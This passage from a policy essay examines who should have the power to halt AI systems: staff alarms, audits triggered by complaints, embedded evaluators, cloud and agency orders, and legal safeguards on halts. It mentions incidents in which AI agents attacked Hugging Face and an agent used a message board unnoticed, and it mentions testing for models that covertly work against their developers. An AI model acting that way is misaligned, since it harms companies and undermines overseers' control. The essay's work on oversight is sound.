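The people who see a danger first often can't stop it. American law lets a worker refuse a task that he reasonably believes would kill or seriously injure him, a right the Supreme Court recognised in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* in 1980. Refusing protects him but doesn't stop the plant. California's refinery rule goes further by letting any employee recommend a shutdown to the operator who can order one.

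An AI laboratory could copy this by letting any employee recommend stopping a test and giving whoever is on call the authority to stop it. That might have helped OpenAI in late May, when one team saw an agent using a message board but the leaders who later handled the July incident didn't hear of it. It probably wouldn't have helped on 27 June, because the staff on call could have stopped the test but advised against doing so. To cover that case, the laboratory could require anyone who turns down a recommendation to record the reason, and have someone outside the team read it within a day.

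People who raise an alarm also need to know that it got through. On modern British trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or carry on to the next platform. In 2013, passengers at Holland Park station in London pulled the alarm as smoke filled a carriage. Nobody told them the alarm had worked, and the doors stayed shut, so about thirteen people, some of them children, climbed out onto the track. Perez reports that the same thing happened at Clapham Common a decade later. Similarly, an employee who hears nothing after reporting a dangerous model may turn to someone else, such as a journalist.

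The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required engine drivers, guards and gatekeepers to carry small explosive charges, which they could place on the rails as a signal to stop. A driver who ran over one had to stop before going on cautiously. Many people could order a stop because it was brief and usually did little harm. A laboratory could similarly let any member of its safety staff pause a research run for an hour. Some would misuse this power, as some train passengers do. The train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

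Staff are more likely to speak up if their employer can't punish them for it. California and Connecticut now forbid frontier developers, the firms that build the most capable models, from retaliating against an employee responsible for safety who reports a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee can take the report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, keep anyone who uses it informed, and report to their directors every quarter.

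These laws cover only people who work for frontier developers, so they wouldn't protect an official who realised that a scheme like Robodebt was unlawful, or a doctor at an insurance company. The Attorney General also has no power under American AI law to halt a running model, so the report may reach someone who can do little with it.

### Complaints, audits and lawsuits

Members of the public have less standing than staff. Under the EU's AI Act, an authority that receives a complaint only has to take it into account. A stronger rule would require the authority to count similar complaints and investigate once there were enough.

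In the earlier example, a system makes a million decisions and gets 20% wrong, and 2% of the people wrongly affected object. At one complaint for every 250 decisions, 50 complaints would arrive after about 12,500 decisions, when 2,500 people had received a wrong decision. The authority should count complaints when people file them. If it waited for 50 successful appeals, and each took six months, a scheme that sent 20,000 notices a week would send about 520,000 more in the meantime. But 50 complaints should start an audit rather than a halt, because anybody can organise that many.

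The audit result could then determine whether the system is halted, under a limit set in advance like the ones stock exchanges use. Suppose the limit is a 5% error rate and an auditor checks 200 random decisions a week. Halting the system for more than ten errors would be too strict, because a system that was wrong exactly 5% of the time would exceed ten by chance in about 42% of audits. Halting it at 17 or more errors would reduce that to about 2%. Under that rule, a system that was wrong 10% of the time would fail about 79% of audits, and one that was wrong 20% of the time would fail almost all of them.

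Over a year of weekly audits, a system exactly at the limit would have about a 70% chance of at least one false halt, which gives its operator a good reason to stay well below 5%. The method works for systems that make decisions in bulk, but not against an agent that breaks into a company in an afternoon.

Organisations can also sue on behalf of people who don't know that a system has harmed them, as civil-liberties groups did over the Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI. Perez finds that courts handle large, systemic harms better than small ones spread across many victims, partly because courts depend on a claimant coming forward. An organisation can be that claimant, but courts would still be slow, so a judge would also need the power to suspend the system during the case. A failed audit would be good evidence for suspending it.

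### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Complaints and audits help only once a system is making decisions about the public. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so outsiders who tested only finished products wouldn't have come across it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue for placing outside testers inside the laboratories. The argument is sound, even though Apollo, which tests models for signs that they covertly work against their developers, wants to be one of those testers.

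In September Amodei proposed such embedded evaluators, who would have an employee's access and the right to publish. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, saying that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

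The choice of Accenture looks odd because the company would struggle to meet the standard in Anthropic's own legislative proposals. *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have developers engage an independent evaluator to publish a review of their risk reports. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the evaluator could have no financial ties to the developer, and that a rating and assignment system would keep companies from picking the most lenient evaluator.

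METR is a better candidate. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and computing credit. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic can't block METR's publications. Anthropic can have certain material removed, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, but METR may describe the kind of material removed and say whether it agrees with the removal.

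This is a clear improvement on METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose. But the team is still very small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

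On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, for what it calls a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. It is voluntary and doesn't mention halting an AI system.

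Connecticut will try a more formal version from 2027 to 2030. The state may approve up to five organisations to check whether models meet standards for reducing risk, and courts may consider the results in some private lawsuits. Developers can decline to take part, and Perez notes that the organisations can't then compel them to give access.

As of December 2026, none of these arrangements appeared to let an evaluator order a halt. Anthropic compares METR's role with that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, but those inspectors work for an agency that can give the bank orders. METR can publish its findings but has to rely on others to act on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. One remedy would be to give evaluators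 the standing of a refinery employee, so that they could recommend a pause and the company would have to accept or refuse in writing, with a copy to a regulator.

### Comparing the possible holders

Lawmakers haven't settled who should give the order, as Klaassen and Frazier complain. The table gives a rough comparison of the candidates.

| Holder | Speed | Knowledge | Independence | Reach | Main risk |
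| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's staff | Minutes | Know the model best, but see little of its effects elsewhere | None from the developer | The developer's own servers | Carrying on for commercial reasons |
| Deployer | Minutes, if its contract allows | Sees the effects on its own customers | Some, unless it depends on the system | Its own use | Having no substitute, so never stopping |
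| Government agency | Hours to days | What companies report and inspectors find | Independent of the developer, less so of politicians | Companies in its territory | Punishing critics or favouring rivals |
| Court | Days to months | What the parties present | The most | Whoever the order names | Acting too late |
| Cloud company under orders | Minutes after the order | Knows who rents which machines, often not what they run | Little, if the developer is a big customer | Every copy on its machines | Cutting off other customers |

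Every candidate has weaknesses. In TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful*, a collection of short expert comments, Ryoji Morii warns that officials or companies can abuse a power that is too concentrated, and that one spread too widely is useless when it is needed. Another contributor, Mike Litvinenko, would let laboratories keep their own emergency stop but give the formal authority to a public body with technical skill, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight. This division is sensible because the developer can act in the first minutes and the public body can act if the developer won't.

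The fear of political abuse has some basis. TechRound reports that a federal judge found the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech. That case concerned government purchasing, but an official who wanted to punish a company could do much more damage with the power to switch off its models.

Deployers get less attention than governments and laboratories, though they are often the first to see harm. In *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, Duffus and May (2026) argue that every high-risk system in a bank needs a named person who can take it offline. Committees that share this authority tend to stall when speed matters. Duffus and May cite a survey of 230 American banking professionals, about 72% of whom felt least prepared either to report AI failures to regulators or to shut a model off. Both work for Wolters Kluwer, which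 ran the survey and sells compliance services, so they have an interest in banks feeling unprepared.

The point about contracts is still convincing. Banks usually buy AI from other companies, and the person named to halt a system has no real authority unless the contract gives the bank the right to stop it. That person also needs a tested fallback, since managers won't switch off a system the bank can't work without.

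### Perez's proposals

Perez would spread the power across everyone who controls part of an AI system. He identifies six sites where someone can halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Whoever controls a site would have to maintain the ability to stop it and do so when lawfully ordered. No law in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply.

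Halting an AI system at several sites requires coordination. When the Conficker worm began to infect computers in November 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers formed a voluntary group to contain it. One participant later said the group couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would have quit if it had tried. Perez would therefore require a plan, before deployment, that binds every party whose cooperation a halt needs. Those parties would also have to check that a stop order is genuine, using a system the agent can't influence.

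Such a plan could be hard to write. The hospital's purchasing agent depends on a developer, a cloud company, a bank and many suppliers, and a small hospital can't negotiate with them all. Standard contract terms would make the duty more realistic.

Perez would back up these private duties with an emergency public power. The agency that oversees a system could order cloud companies, model-hosting sites, and operators of the gateways between agents and their tools to interrupt a specified activity when needed to prevent serious, imminent harm. The order would have to limit disruption to other users. This power would reach further than the AI Kill Switch Act, which applies to the company operating the model, and only after an incident. In the United States, Congress would first have to choose an agency, because the executive order of June 2026 divides AI-security work among five officials without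 naming a lead.

The agency also needs evidence. California, New York and the European Union collect reports of serious incidents but don't publish them. Perez proposes three changes to the EU's rules for the organisations that use AI:

- They could see how the provider had tested the system.
- They would report a serious incident to the authority and the provider at the same time, where the Act now has them tell the provider first.
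- Credible evidence from them would oblige the authority to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

The deadline would be especially useful in cases like the earlier hiring example, where nothing obliged the Belgian authority to finish its evaluation quickly.

Perez also wants outside evaluators to have a legal right to inspect models and the developer's tests, contest the findings and get an answer from the supervising authority. METR would then be legally entitled to do some of what Anthropic now permits it to do. He leaves open whether certification should be compulsory and how the public would oversee the evaluators. The EU's panel of independent scientists can already raise an alert about a general-purpose model, but only the Commission can compel a developer to give access.

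Perez expects some halts to fail, so he also proposes protections that don't depend on them. Equipment that an agent controls would need a clearly marked manual stop that anyone could use. In his example, a child with no account is home alone when an agent lets an oven overheat, and the child needs a way to turn it off. The authority that orders halts would need a plan for working without the systems it may switch off, just as hospitals and banks would need plans for maintaining a minimum service.

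Some of an agent's actions would take effect only after a delay. A bank might hold a transfer, for example, or a company might keep a deleted file recoverable. The delay has to be longer than the time people take to notice a problem and respond. OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes to send an alert and another 30 for staff to assess it, so a ten-minute hold on payments would achieve little there. Longer holds would slow honest business, and Perez would limit them to actions whose possible harm justifies the wait. Institutions would also keep offline copies of essential records, and individuals would have a right to store copies of critical medical and financial records where no agent could alter them.

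### A halt that a court blocked

Powers like these also make it easier to order a halt by mistake. After the blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. Hornbeck Offshore Services sued, and a federal district court blocked what it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The court faulted the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed.

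The FAA also generalised from a few failures, but every 737 MAX shared the suspected design and software. The court saw no such link between the rigs. By the same reasoning, a fault in one AI model can justify stopping that model everywhere, but halting every advanced model because one company's agents attacked Hugging Face would need separate evidence about the other models. The department had a fair point that nobody knows the cause early in an investigation, so nobody can say which rigs share it. A short halt for inspections would probably have been easier to defend than stopping everyone for six months.

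Hornbeck's victory achieved little. The department withdrew the moratorium and issued a second one with the same effect. The district court held the department in contempt and awarded legal fees of more than $500,000, but in 2013 an appeals court reversed the contempt ruling because the injunction had covered only the first moratorium. An official who loses in court over an AI halt could do the same, unless the law also bars a new order based on the same evidence.

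The drilling moratorium did lasting economic harm. Rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites an estimate of roughly 60,000 lost jobs and a 71% fall in deepwater permits. The spill also did a lot of damage, so it is hard to tell how much of this the moratorium caused. But a company that defeats a halt in court still doesn't get back the rigs that have moved abroad or, in the case of AI, the customers who have switched to another model.

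### What each safeguard costs in speed

**Time limits** don't delay the start of a halt, but an order may expire before anyone has fixed the fault. Fable 5 was offline for about 18 days, so a 72-hour order would have needed five renewals. Officials may also just reissue the same order, as the second drilling moratorium shows. Perez would allow a renewal only if officials show again that it is necessary. Someone other than the official who issued the order should judge whether they have shown this.

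**Published reasons** take time to write, though an agency that has evidence can summarise it in a few paragraphs. Publishing too much could help attackers exploit the fault, so the agency could give the company its full reasons with the order and publish a summary a few days later, once the immediate danger has passed. Writing the reasons would take perhaps an hour, and could wait until after the halt if people were in immediate danger.

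**Rapid court review** also doesn't delay the halt if the company has to obey while it appeals. The review needs to be rapid because a halt harms the business immediately. The Fable 5 controls ended before any judge had ruled on Legion LegalTech's case. But a judge who has only a few days may misunderstand the technical evidence and lift a necessary halt. An expert panel independent of both sides could help, if its members already had access to the model.

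**Two-party approval** delays the order to halt. Suppose two officials each recognise 90% of real emergencies, mistake 10% of false alarms for real ones, and take up to an hour to answer.

| Rule | Real emergencies missed | False alarms that cause a halt | Average wait if both would approve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One official decides | 10% | 10% | 30 minutes |
| Both must approve | 19% | 1% | 40 minutes |
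| Either can order a halt | 1% | 19% | 20 minutes |

These figures hold only if the officials judge independently, and two people who read the same mistaken report may well make the same mistake. Requiring both to approve prevents most false halts but nearly doubles the number of missed emergencies. It is better to let either official order a short halt and require both to extend it. Most false halts would then end within a day or two.

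**Compensation** would help companies that lose money through a mistaken halt, but it could make officials hesitate. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in about $25 million in 18 days, and an agency that had to pay that sum from its own budget might wait for more evidence than it should. Paying from general government funds would reduce the pressure to wait, as would paying only when the order was unreasonable on the evidence available at the time. Under the second rule, though, a customer such as Legion LegalTech could lose its business to a reasonable mistake and get nothing.
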